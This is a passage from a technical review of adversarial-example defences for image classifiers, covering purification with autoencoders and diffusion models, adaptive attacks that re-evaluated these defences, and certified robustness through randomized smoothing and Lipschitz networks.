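The other eight defences that Croce and colleagues examined also adjust the image or the network during classification, and took from 2 to 518 times as long as the network alone. Five of them protect networks that were already robust. Under adaptive or transferred attacks, none of the five improved robustness, and four made the network slightly easier to attack. For example, an auxiliary network meant to make images look unattacked reduced robust accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8%. The remaining three defences protect weak networks. Two of them raised robust accuracy by less than five points, and the third, which uses a score-based generative model, raised it by 33.7 points.

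Most of these defences don't project onto a data manifold, so the results don't test the margin theory. But one of them is an excellent test of the measurements. It shifts each image in whatever direction makes the classifier more confident of the label it already gives. Apart from rare rounding errors, this can't change any label, so the decision boundary and every margin stay the same.

The original evaluation nevertheless reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The extra confidence leaves gradient-based attacks with very little gradient to follow. Croce and colleagues ran an attack that uses only the final label, and accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. Perturbations computed on the undefended network reduced the defended network's accuracy further, to 63.7%. At least 15 of the reported 79 points were therefore an artefact of the attack used in the original evaluation.

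### Measured distances for earlier defences

Robust accuracy at a single perturbation limit is a poor substitute for the projected margin. A few early tests come close to measuring that margin. MagNet (2017) puts autoencoders in front of an existing classifier. A detector rejects images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, and a reformer passes the rest through another autoencoder to bring them closer to the data manifold. MagNet is trained without adversarial examples. APE-GAN (2017) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to turn attacked images into clean ones that a second network can't distinguish from real images.

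In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) searched for the smallest ℓ2 change to each of 1,000 test images that would make the classifier assign it to a randomly chosen wrong class. They did this with and without each defence. For comparison, they tested a defence with no projection, which trains the classifier on noisy images and limits the size of its activations.

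| Data set and defence | Average distance without defence | With defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MagNet | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10, APE-GAN | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy training | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| MNIST, MagNet | 1.64 | 2.25 | 1.37 |
| MNIST, APE-GAN | 2.04 | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, noisy training | 2.04 | 2.58 | 1.26 |

The projected distances are longer in all four cases, so the embeddings seem to help a little. But the increase is far below the factor of four to six that Shamir and colleagues found for attacks confined to their estimated manifolds. It is also not much larger than the increase from noisy training, and on MNIST, noisy training did better than APE-GAN.

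These distances aren't margins in the strict sense, because reaching a chosen class takes a longer change than reaching the nearest wrong class. They may also be too long because a search can miss a shorter change. MagNet's figures probably overstate the effect of projection, because the attacked images also had to get past the detector. Carlini and Wagner also trained 32 autoencoders of their own instead of using the defender's, and making each change strong enough to carry over to the defender's added further length. But neither embedding is an exact projection, so a better one might increase the distances more.

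Carlini and Wagner also examined why the attack on APE-GAN works. The generator increased the attacked images' average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8. These figures don't match the distances in the table and may be squared lengths, but the distance would increase either way. An exact projection can at most double the length of a change to an image, but a trained network has no such limit.

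### Adversarial images on the manifold

An embedding can also fail because the on-manifold margin is small. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this with Defense-GAN, which protects an MNIST classifier by searching for the image closest to the input that its generator can produce. They found generated images that lay close to real digits but had a different label. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged because they are already on the generator's manifold, so by their account the principle behind the defence has 0% robust accuracy.

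The actual Defense-GAN did better than its ideal version because its imprecise search moves even images that are already on the manifold, which disrupted the attack. A second attack, aimed at the real system, succeeded 45% of the time, leaving accuracy at 55%. This result isn't evidence in favour of projection, since the protection comes from the projection's errors. It's also unclear how much accuracy would remain under a better attack.

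*PixelDefend (2017)* uses a generative model that assigns probabilities to images. It searches for the most probable image within a small distance of the input and passes that image to the classifier. The paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. Computing the gradient through this long search is difficult, and the original evaluation treated an attack on the whole system as infeasible. Because the cleaned image is nearly the same as the input, Athalye and colleagues ran the search normally but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. This attack reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

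### When the attacker does not know about the defence

Defenders can reply that a real attacker often won't know which embedding is in place. Chen and colleagues argue this because the details of the control system are not public in practice, and they note that an earlier competition on adversarial defences used the same oblivious setting. *MagNet* likewise claimed to protect only against attackers who know the classifier and know that MagNet is in use, but don't have MagNet's parameters.

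The reply supports a narrower claim, that changes computed for the bare network usually stop working once the embedding is added. The oblivious tests are good evidence for this. The claim could be useful to someone who adds a secret embedding to a public network and expects attackers to reuse images made for the public version. The 63.89% figure is meaningful for this purpose, though the result depends heavily on the attack, as the 11% and 76% in the 2021 tests show.

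Such protection requires more secrecy than it may seem to. Carlini and Wagner kept to MagNet's conditions, under which the defender's parameters are secret, and still succeeded on at least 99% of images, because attacks on their own autoencoders also worked on the defender's. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and query the system. An attacker who can query the system may not need to know about the embedding at all. Croce and colleagues used a label-only attack that requires only the answers to about 10,000 queries per image, with no other access to the network or its defence.

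## Attacks on classifiers protected by diffusion models

Diffusion models generate more realistic images than the autoencoders and GANs used in earlier defences, so projection with them is more likely to enlarge the margin. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion defence, had a reported robust accuracy of 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Better attacks have since reduced this to between 42% and 47%, and attacks that are given the defence's random numbers in advance reduce it to 24% or less. Ordinary classifiers have about 0% robust accuracy at this limit, so purification probably enlarges the margin, but by much less than the first figures suggested.

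### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove random noise from images. It can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into an embedding, which they named DiffPure. It works in three steps:

1. Add noise to the input x. The result is √α · x + √(1 − α) · n, where n holds a standard normal random number for every pixel value and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises.
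2. Run the diffusion model from that noise level back to zero in many small steps. Each step removes some of the noise that the network predicts and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. Give the resulting image to the unchanged classifier.

Tests on CIFAR-10 mostly use the first 100 of the model's 1,000 noise steps, which makes α about 0.9. On the 0-to-1 scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16 per value, five times the attack limit of 8/255. This noise is meant to mask the attacker's change while leaving enough of the image for the model to rebuild it.

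Too much noise destroys the image as well as the adversarial perturbation. In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report that raising DiffPure's noise level on ImageNet from 0.2 to 0.3 of the full range increased robust accuracy from 40.6% to 48.2%. At 0.4, robust accuracy fell to 41.7%, and accuracy on clean images dropped from 72.9% to 61.7%.

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems, but neither gives a margin. One is that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that this doesn't guarantee that a purified image keeps its class. The other theorem bounds the distance from the purified image to the clean one by the length of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound is never smaller than the length of the attacker's change, so it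 can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original. For CIFAR-10 at the usual noise level, one of the extra terms is over 13, almost half the length of a typical image.

### What margin means for a random embedding

DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so it can give the same image different labels, and the system has no single decision boundary. If we fix all the random numbers, the embedding becomes an ordinary function, and the composed classifier has an ordinary boundary and margin. We could also define the margin as the distance to the nearest input whose most frequent label differs from that of the original. Certificates based on denoising bound a margin of this second kind. Most experiments classify each attacked image with fresh noise, which measures neither margin.

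These two margins can be very different. Suppose the noise selects one of 100 flat boundaries with equal probability, and each lies at distance 1 from the image, in mutually perpendicular directions. With the noise fixed, the margin is 1. For a single change to succeed half the time, it must cross 50 boundaries, which requires a length of √50, or about 7. A change of length 1 crosses at most one boundary, so if the attacker can't predict the noise, it succeeds at most 1% of the time. Randomness alone can therefore produce high robust accuracy even if no individual embedding enlarges the margin.

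### The first results and the re-evaluations

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack and reported gains over adversarial training of up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with other attacks. The next table gives DiffPure's results at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on 512 test images. The last figure in it is for a larger classifier and comes from *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

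| Test | How the attack computed gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, purifier treated as leaving the image unchanged | Through the classifier only | 81.5% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with repeated sampling | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack | Shortened denoising | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with repeated sampling | Shortened denoising | 46.8% |
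| Dou and colleagues, PGD with repeated sampling | Exact | 42.2% |

With 512 images, sampling error alone is about ±4 points, so the last two figures are consistent with each other. The fall from 74.4% to 46.8% is far too large to be due to chance, and the only change was in how the attack computed its gradients.

An attack that follows the gradient of the whole system must work backwards through every denoising step. Ordinary back-propagation stores the intermediate values of all these steps, which can take more memory than a graphics card has. The adjoint method avoids this by solving a second differential equation that recomputes the values, but numerical errors can make the resulting gradient wrong. Lee and Kim instead removed the same total noise in fewer, larger steps and back-propagated through those. The resulting gradient is also approximate, but evidently much better. More recent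 tests compute exact gradients by storing some of the intermediate values and recomputing the rest. *DiffAttack* (2023) also attributes the failure of earlier attacks partly to gradients that vanish or explode over many steps.

Attackers can address the randomness by sampling repeatedly. The gradient from a single run depends partly on that run's noise, so a change that fools one run may fail on the next. Lee and Kim averaged gradients over 20 runs at each of 200 attack steps. This takes 4,000 purifications per image, which is why the test sets were small. AutoAttack was designed mainly for classifiers without randomness. It usually stops once the label flips, and a change that only just succeeds will often fail when DiffPure draws new noise.

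The same improvements damaged a related defence, GDMP, even more, reducing its robust accuracy from 75.6% to 24.1%. GDMP steers each denoising step towards the input image, so it resembles a nearest-point projection more than DiffPure does. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this steering rebuilds the attacker's change along with the image. A purifier may therefore have to move an image further than the nearest realistic one to remove an adaptive attack.

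On ImageNet, PGD with repeated sampling at 4/255 left DiffPure with 38.7% accuracy. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports 42.2% for Lee and Kim's own defence, which purifies an image several times with gradually increasing noise. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested this defence only with the attack that had worked on DiffPure, not one designed for it. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to about 20%.

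### Where purification moves an image

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean originals, although its success is usually explained by saying that it moves them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80. Purification also increased the distance on ImageNet, for several types of attack and even for random noise.

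An exact projection onto a manifold that contains the clean image could at most double the distance, to 2.15, so DiffPure is far from an exact projection. But moving away from the original needn't be harmful, because purification moves the clean image too, and the classifier labels most purified clean images correctly. The margin depends on how far apart the clean and attacked images are after purification with the same noise.

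Yuezhang and Wei added small random changes, with an average length of 1.00, to an image and purified all the results with the same fixed noise. The purified images lay only 0.24 from their common centre, compared with 3.28 when the noise varied between runs. The defence's randomness therefore moves an image far more than the attacker's change does.

A simple model explains the compression. Suppose the data are normally distributed with variance σ² in some direction. A small denoising step of size h multiplies changes in that direction by

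1 − h/σ².

With h = 0.009, 10% of a change along a direction with variance 0.01 remains, compared with 99% along a direction with variance 1. A diffusion model has much the same effect on real images, shrinking changes off the manifold and mostly preserving those along it. This is a gradual version of projection, centred on a point that depends on the noise.

The compression rate is the length of a small random change after purification divided by its length before. If it is 0.231 and the unprotected classifier's boundary is at distance m from the purified clean image, the whole system's boundary should be at a distance of about m/0.231, or 4.3m. Yuezhang and Wei used this reasoning to predict robust accuracy at 8/255 with the noise fixed. They compared standard DiffPure with a version that skips the initial noise and one that adds no fresh noise while denoising.

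| Purifier | Compression rate | Implied increase in margin | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.231 | 4.3 times | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| No initial noise | 0.195 | 5.1 times | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| No fresh noise | 0.281 | 3.6 times | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are close even though they use random changes and an attacker can choose changes that purification barely shrinks. In the linear theory, projection shrinks a random change by √(d/r), the same factor by which it enlarges the margin of a randomly oriented flat boundary, which may explain why the predictions work. An attacker who stays on the manifold avoids this shrinkage but can use only the on-manifold part of the classifier's slope. A rate of 0.231 would correspond to about 164 dimensions, not far from the 216 principal components that hold 95% of CIFAR-10's variance.

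The absolute accuracies are less certain than the ratios. The accuracies imply that over a quarter of clean images lie more than about 1.8/255 from the unprotected classifier's boundary, but Croce and colleagues' unprotected network had 0% accuracy at 2/255. Their network was much smaller, which may explain part of the difference, but Yuezhang and Wei's search may also have missed smaller changes that cross the boundary.

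In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at individual pixel values rather than whole images. They changed every value of an image by 16/255, up or down at random, and compared the purified result with the purified clean image, averaging each over ten runs. They repeated this with five random patterns. The output stayed within 2/255 of the clean output for all five patterns at relatively few locations. More often, it shifted in the same direction every time, whichever way the input had changed. They conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and mostly smooth or redirect it.

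This agrees with Yuezhang and Wei's distances, but the method probably exaggerates the effect for random purifiers. All five comparisons use the same clean average, so any random error in it shifts all five differences in the same direction. Even if the input changes had no effect, the clean average would be the highest or lowest of the six averages at a third of the locations.

### Attacks that know the noise

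Yuezhang and Wei also gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use. This removes the protection unpredictability provides and leaves an ordinary composed classifier to attack.

| Data set and limit | Noise unknown, one run per gradient | Noise unknown, averaged gradients | Noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

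The first column overstates the effect of randomness because its attacks were weak. Even the averaged attack left 59.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Lee and Kim's left 46.8%. The ImageNet attacks computed gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged, which works poorly against diffusion models, so 29.5% is probably too high as well. Yuezhang and Wei report that a concurrent study that also fixed the noise found only 16.8% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

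They attribute the whole gap between known and unknown noise to gradient masking, meaning that the attack fails because it can't find a useful slope. Their own measurements suggest that part of the protection is real. The best attack directions for two different noise draws had an average cosine of 0.08, so no single direction can have an average cosine above √0.08, or about 0.28, with the best directions for many draws. If the boundaries are roughly flat, an attacker who doesn't know the noise needs a change about 3.5 times as long as one who does, however good the optimization is. The averaged gradients in the experiment reached a cosine of 0.17, so a better attack could close some of the gap but not all of it.

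This protection depends on the defence drawing fresh, unpredictable noise and on the attacker having few attempts. If an attacked image fools 20% of runs, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the system at least once. A majority vote over many runs would prevent this, but it would require many more purifications per image.

### Realistic reconstructions without randomness

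Räber and colleagues studied purifiers without randomness, using image-compression networks placed in front of an ImageNet classifier. These networks reduce an image to a compact code and then rebuild the image from that code. Some have an adjustable setting for realism, which is how closely the rebuilt images match the distribution of natural images. A realistic network fills in plausible details, such as the texture of leaves, where the code has lost the original ones.

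The table shows results for one adjustable network, called CRDR, on 5,000 images. The attack was white-box PGD with a limit of 4/255.

| Attack steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Realism improved accuracy at every attack strength. Part of this advantage came from higher accuracy on clean images, but the high-realism version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy after 400 steps (31%, compared with 17%). Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic reconstructions stay within the distribution the classifier was trained on, and that the invented details obscure the attacker's change. This explanation resembles the argument for projecting inputs onto the data manifold.

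They checked whether realism merely hides the gradients. A different compression network, Hyperprior, kept 79% accuracy under white-box PGD, and replacing its gradients with random numbers made no difference. An attack that used a second network to imitate Hyperprior reduced its accuracy to 1%, so it was not actually robust. Against CRDR at 4/255, attacks using the true gradients worked better than attacks using an imitation. The classification loss around attacked images was about equally irregular at low and high realism, but roughly six times as irregular as for the classifier alone, so both versions may still be less robust than they appear.

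The number of attack steps greatly affects these results. Räber and colleagues describe CRDR's 35.9% accuracy after ten steps as similar to the published diffusion results, but after 400 steps CRDR's accuracy was only about half as high. The diffusion defences' ImageNet figures may also come from attacks that were too short. Nguyen and colleagues, following Lee and Kim's procedure, use 200 steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet.

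### Newer purifiers and independent tests

Developers have continued to report higher accuracy under attack. Pei and colleagues add more noise to the parts of an image that the classifier relies on most and less noise elsewhere. Dou and colleagues use a network that hides patches of an image and rebuilds them from the rest, and they adjust the input until the rebuilt patches fit. Both groups tested their methods on 512 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255.

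| Method | PGD, 200 steps and 20 samples | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | 59.4% | 80.5% |
| Dou and colleagues, without classifier fine-tuning | 50.6% | 65.0% |
| Dou and colleagues, with classifier fine-tuning | 62.1% | 75.8% |

Dou and colleagues' defense reaches 62.1% robust accuracy under PGD, which is no better than the 63.4% they report for the best adversarially trained model in their comparison. They claim an advantage based on the defense's 75.8% under AutoAttack, but accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lower PGD figure is the one to compare. More than 11 of the 62.1 points come from fine-tuning the purifier to help the classifier, which means the purifier is trained for classification as well as for rebuilding images.

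Their attack also has a weakness. The purifier adjusts each pixel according to the sign of a gradient, and the sign function has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Even an exact gradient therefore can't show how the correction would respond to a small change in the input. An attack that replaced the sign with a smoother function might do better.

Pei and colleagues computed gradients through a shortened process, as Lee and Kim recommend. Their comparison table lists DiffPure at 56.8% under PGD, ten points above Lee and Kim's figure, so small leads in such tables mean little. On ImageNet, they report 60.1% for their own method. They give the attack limit as 8/255, but their figures for two adversarially trained networks are identical to those Räber and colleagues list at 4/255.

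Nguyen and colleagues' defence, NADD, uses much more noise than DiffPure. To keep the image recognisable, it pulls the result towards a random point at a chosen, moderate distance from the input. It achieves 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255 and takes about one second per image, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's defence. Since AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of other randomised purifiers, this accuracy is weak evidence of a larger margin.

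Wang and colleagues independently tested some recent purifiers, including Pei and colleagues' method. They attacked a simple diffusion purifier that used only three denoising steps, then gave the altered images to the other defences. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to the purifier being tested. The test used 500 ImageNet-style images that every system had classified correctly and limited the perturbation to 4/255.

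| Purifier | Errors under an oblivious attack | Errors under the transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| Pei and colleagues | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI, which adapts the noise level to each image | 6.2% | 91.2% |

With Pei and colleagues' method, therefore, at most 30.4% of the images were still classified correctly, about half of the 60.1% reported in the original paper, even though the attack never used that method's gradients. Wang and colleagues appear to have run the method with less noise than its developers did on ImageNet, so this isn't an exact replication, but it still casts serious doubt on the published figure. The test did not include NADD or Dou and colleagues' purifier, and the results for both come from their developers.

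### How much of the robustness comes from projection

We can divide DiffPure's original 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 into three parts. Better gradients and repeated sampling removed 24 to 28 points, which were never real robustness. Attacks that knew the noise removed about another 18 to 23 points, or up to 30 if the concurrent figure of 16.8% is more accurate. Most of this second part is due to randomness, though a better attack that doesn't know the noise would probably remove some of it too. Projection accounts for at most the remaining 17 to 24 points. These ranges are approximate because the studies used different classifiers and attacks.

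Even a small share of the accuracy can reflect a large increase in the margin, because ordinary networks start with very small margins. Compression rates suggest that the fixed-noise margin grows about fourfold. The evidence is discouraging for networks that are already robust. When Räber and colleagues put the high-realism version of CRDR in front of 11 of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, accuracy under attack fell for every one.

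## Proved lower bounds on the margin

A certificate can confirm that a system with an embedding has a large margin, which a failed attack cannot do. The certificates that work for large image models come from a vote over many noisy copies of the input. When a diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before classification, these certificates guarantee an ℓ2 margin of at least 0.5 for about 65% of CIFAR-10 test images. A standard network has 0% accuracy under attacks of that size. In the ℓ∞ norm, the margins guaranteed by the same certificates are well below the usual attack limit of 8/255.

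### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the bound that most later work uses. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image x, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value, records the label that f gives the result, and repeats this with fresh noise. It then returns the most frequent label. If f gives that label with probability p, and p is above one half, the label of g stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

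R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal random number stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. This is the exact formula for two classes and a safe one for more. If we also know that the runner-up has probability q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which for q = 0.05 gives 0.73.

The proof asks how quickly the vote can turn. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The share of copies with the original label falls fastest if f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and in that case the share after the move is

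Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a move of 0.32 leaves at least 74% of the vote, and a move of 0.64 leaves at least half. No larger radius can be proved from p alone, because f might have this flat boundary.

For a linear classifier, smoothing changes no labels and R equals the exact margin. We can check this on the earlier example with weights (1, 3) and the point (2, 0). With σ = 1, the noise gives the score a standard deviation of √10, so the label is right for 73.6% of noisy copies and R is 0.63. If we project each noisy copy onto the first axis before classifying it, the noise in the second coordinate disappears. The label is then right for 97.7% of copies, which raises R to 2. Both values of R match the margins we calculated before.

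Researchers can't calculate p exactly for a neural network, so they count votes over noisy copies of the input and use a statistical lower bound on p, usually with a 0.1% risk of error. Even if all the copies get the same label, this bound limits the radius to at most 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 3.2σ with 10,000. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

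A large radius therefore needs a large σ, but more noise makes images harder to classify. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 14, nearly half that of a typical image. The certified radius is much smaller than the length of the noise.

### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed keeping an ordinary classifier and putting a denoiser in front of it, which they called denoised smoothing. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used existing diffusion models as the denoisers:

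1. Add noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion model's noise level with (1 − α)/α = σ², where σ is on the model's own pixel scale, and multiply the noisy image by √α.
3. Run the model once to get its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate and count the label.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, 100,000 times on CIFAR-10 or 10,000 times on ImageNet, and calculate R from the counts.

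Steps 2 to 4 are a composed classifier F∘E, and the certificate applies to the vote over its answers.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of test images that a system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

| System | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images, Cohen and colleagues | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
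| Specially trained denoiser, Salman and colleagues | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Noise and adversarial training with extra data | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| The same with a fine-tuned classifier | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Each figure comes from the noise level that worked best at that radius, so one row can combine several systems. On ImageNet, for example, the diffusion system with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 but 0% at radius 1.0, because 10,000 copies are too few to certify a radius that large at this noise level. With σ = 1.0, its certified accuracy is 50.0% at radius 0.5 and 42.0% at radius 1.0.

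With the best noise level for each radius, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 71.1% at radius 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0, 38.1% at 1.5, 29.5% at 2.0 and 13.1% at 3.0. Cohen and colleagues had reached 49%, 37%, 29%, 19% and 12% at the same radii. Carlini and colleagues write that they beat every earlier certified defence up to a radius of 2. Their table shows an earlier method slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, though with 1,000 test images these differences are within sampling error. The same method is clearly ahead at 3.0, with 23.4%.

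The CIFAR-10 result is the best evidence so far that a system with an embedding can have a much larger margin than an ordinary network. The fine-tuned diffusion system has a proved margin of at least 0.5 for about two thirds of the test set, while about half the margins in Paiton and colleagues' standard network were below 0.1. The diffusion system's typical margin is therefore at least five times as large.

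It is less clear how much of this is due to the denoiser. Smoothing without a denoiser reached 63.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 when the classifier had adversarial training and extra data. The classifier used with the diffusion model was also unusually strong, a vision transformer trained on a much larger set of photographs. When Carlini and colleagues replaced it with a Wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%. Fine-tuning the Wide ResNet on denoised images raised accuracy to 63.8%.

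### What the denoiser contributes

The smoothing theorem holds for any function f, including a random one, so the denoiser does not have to project onto a manifold or even remove noise. With a bad denoiser, the certificate is still valid, but the votes are split or go to the wrong class.

Carlini and colleagues showed how much the accuracy depends on the denoiser by training several diffusion models on different ranges of noise. They added noise to images, denoised them once and gave them to the same classifier.

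| Noise used to train the denoiser | Accuracy at σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0.25 | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| Only 0.5 | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Full range of a standard diffusion model | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

With a denoiser trained at the wrong noise level, the classifier's accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing. A denoiser trained on many noise levels works better even when it is used at only one, which helps explain why diffusion models outperform the earlier specially trained denoisers.

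The most realistic images do not give the best votes. A single denoising step produces a blurry image, roughly an average over the clean images that could lie under the noise. The usual process of many random steps produces sharp detail, but it invents some of that detail, which can change the class. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the fresh noise in each step destroys information about the original. In support of this, a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise raised the Wide ResNet's accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 64.0% with one step to 73.0%. Keeping what is left of the original image matters more here than moving it closer to the data manifold, although the argument for projection predicts that moving it closer makes it easier to classify.

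Later work keeps this design. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model and reports higher certified robustness than eight earlier methods. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that diffusion models misjudge the noise in an image, so the denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier to handle this difference raised certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image, so one system can do well at both small and large radii.

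### Smoothing inside a subspace

*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows that a linear projection can improve a certificate more directly. The noisy input passes through a projection Π onto r principal components before it reaches the classifier. Noise of standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√n in n dimensions, but only about σ√r after projection. The noise level could therefore rise by a factor of √(n/r), the same ratio as in Proposition 1, before as much noise reaches the classifier as without the projection.

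Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 of the 1,024 components in each colour of CIFAR-10, which makes the factor 2.26. They got the best results with half that factor, 1.13, so the noise level was only 13% higher than without projection. At this setting, the noise that reaches the classifier is half as long as it would be without projection. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the classifier voting on less noisy images, and little from the larger σ in the formula.

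The experiments compared ResNet-32 networks that used projection with smoothed, adversarially trained networks that did not. Among networks with a certified accuracy of at least 35% at radius 1.0, the one with projection classified about 65% of clean images correctly, and the one without classified about 50%. At very small radii the network without projection did better, because discarding components reduces accuracy somewhat. The networks with projection were trained on projected images, so these results don't show how projection would affect a network that is already trained.

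Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, use nearly the same system but describe its guarantee differently. If the smoothed classifier has a certified radius R inside the subspace, its label is safe from every change δ with

‖Πδ‖ ≤ R.

The certified region is a ball in the subspace, extended without limit in every direction the projection removes. Pfrommer and colleagues report that its volume within the range of valid images is many orders of magnitude larger than with earlier methods.

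However, the certified region's volume is a poor guide to the margin. The guarantee still ends at R for perturbations within the subspace, so the certified ℓ2 margin is R however far the region extends in other directions. Pfrommer and colleagues also found that attacks restricted to low-variance directions, which contribute nothing to accuracy, can fool classifiers that don't use the projection.

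### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

The certificate from a Lipschitz constant L needs no noise, but for ordinary deep networks it is usually far too small. Lipschitz networks avoid this by design. Every layer has a constant of at most 1, for instance because it is orthogonal, so the whole network does too. If L bounds how far the whole list of scores can move, and not just the gap between two of them, the earlier bound becomes

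margin(x) ≥ logit margin(x) / (√2 L).

One pass through the network gives both the label and the certificate, with no sampling error. However, the constraint lowers accuracy and rules out existing networks.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two such networks on CIFAR-10. For SortNet, whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, 22% of clean images had a certified ℓ2 radius below 0.1, 59% below 0.3 and 86% below 0.5. Its certified accuracy at 0.5 was therefore at most 14%, compared with 65.5% for denoised smoothing. For CRM, which limits the constant during training, it was at most 4%. Zhang and colleagues ran both networks as baselines for their own method, so other Lipschitz networks may do considerably better.

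An embedding can easily shrink this kind of certificate or eliminate it. An orthogonal projection has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it does not shrink the certificate. But the autoencoder in the earlier example, which maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 5x₂, 0), stretches some changes by a factor of √26, and the certificate shrinks to about a fifth of its size. An exact projection onto a curved manifold has no finite Lipschitz constant if the nearest point can jump. Smoothing has neither problem, so it is the more natural way to certify a system with a trained embedding.

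### Certifying detection instead of the label

Zhang and colleagues use the Lipschitz inequality for a different guarantee. Suppose that an attacker moves a clean image x by δ and the network gives the result x̂ another label. The original class led by at least the logit margin of x, and the new class now leads by at least the logit margin of x̂. The gap between the two classes has therefore changed by at least the sum of these margins, so

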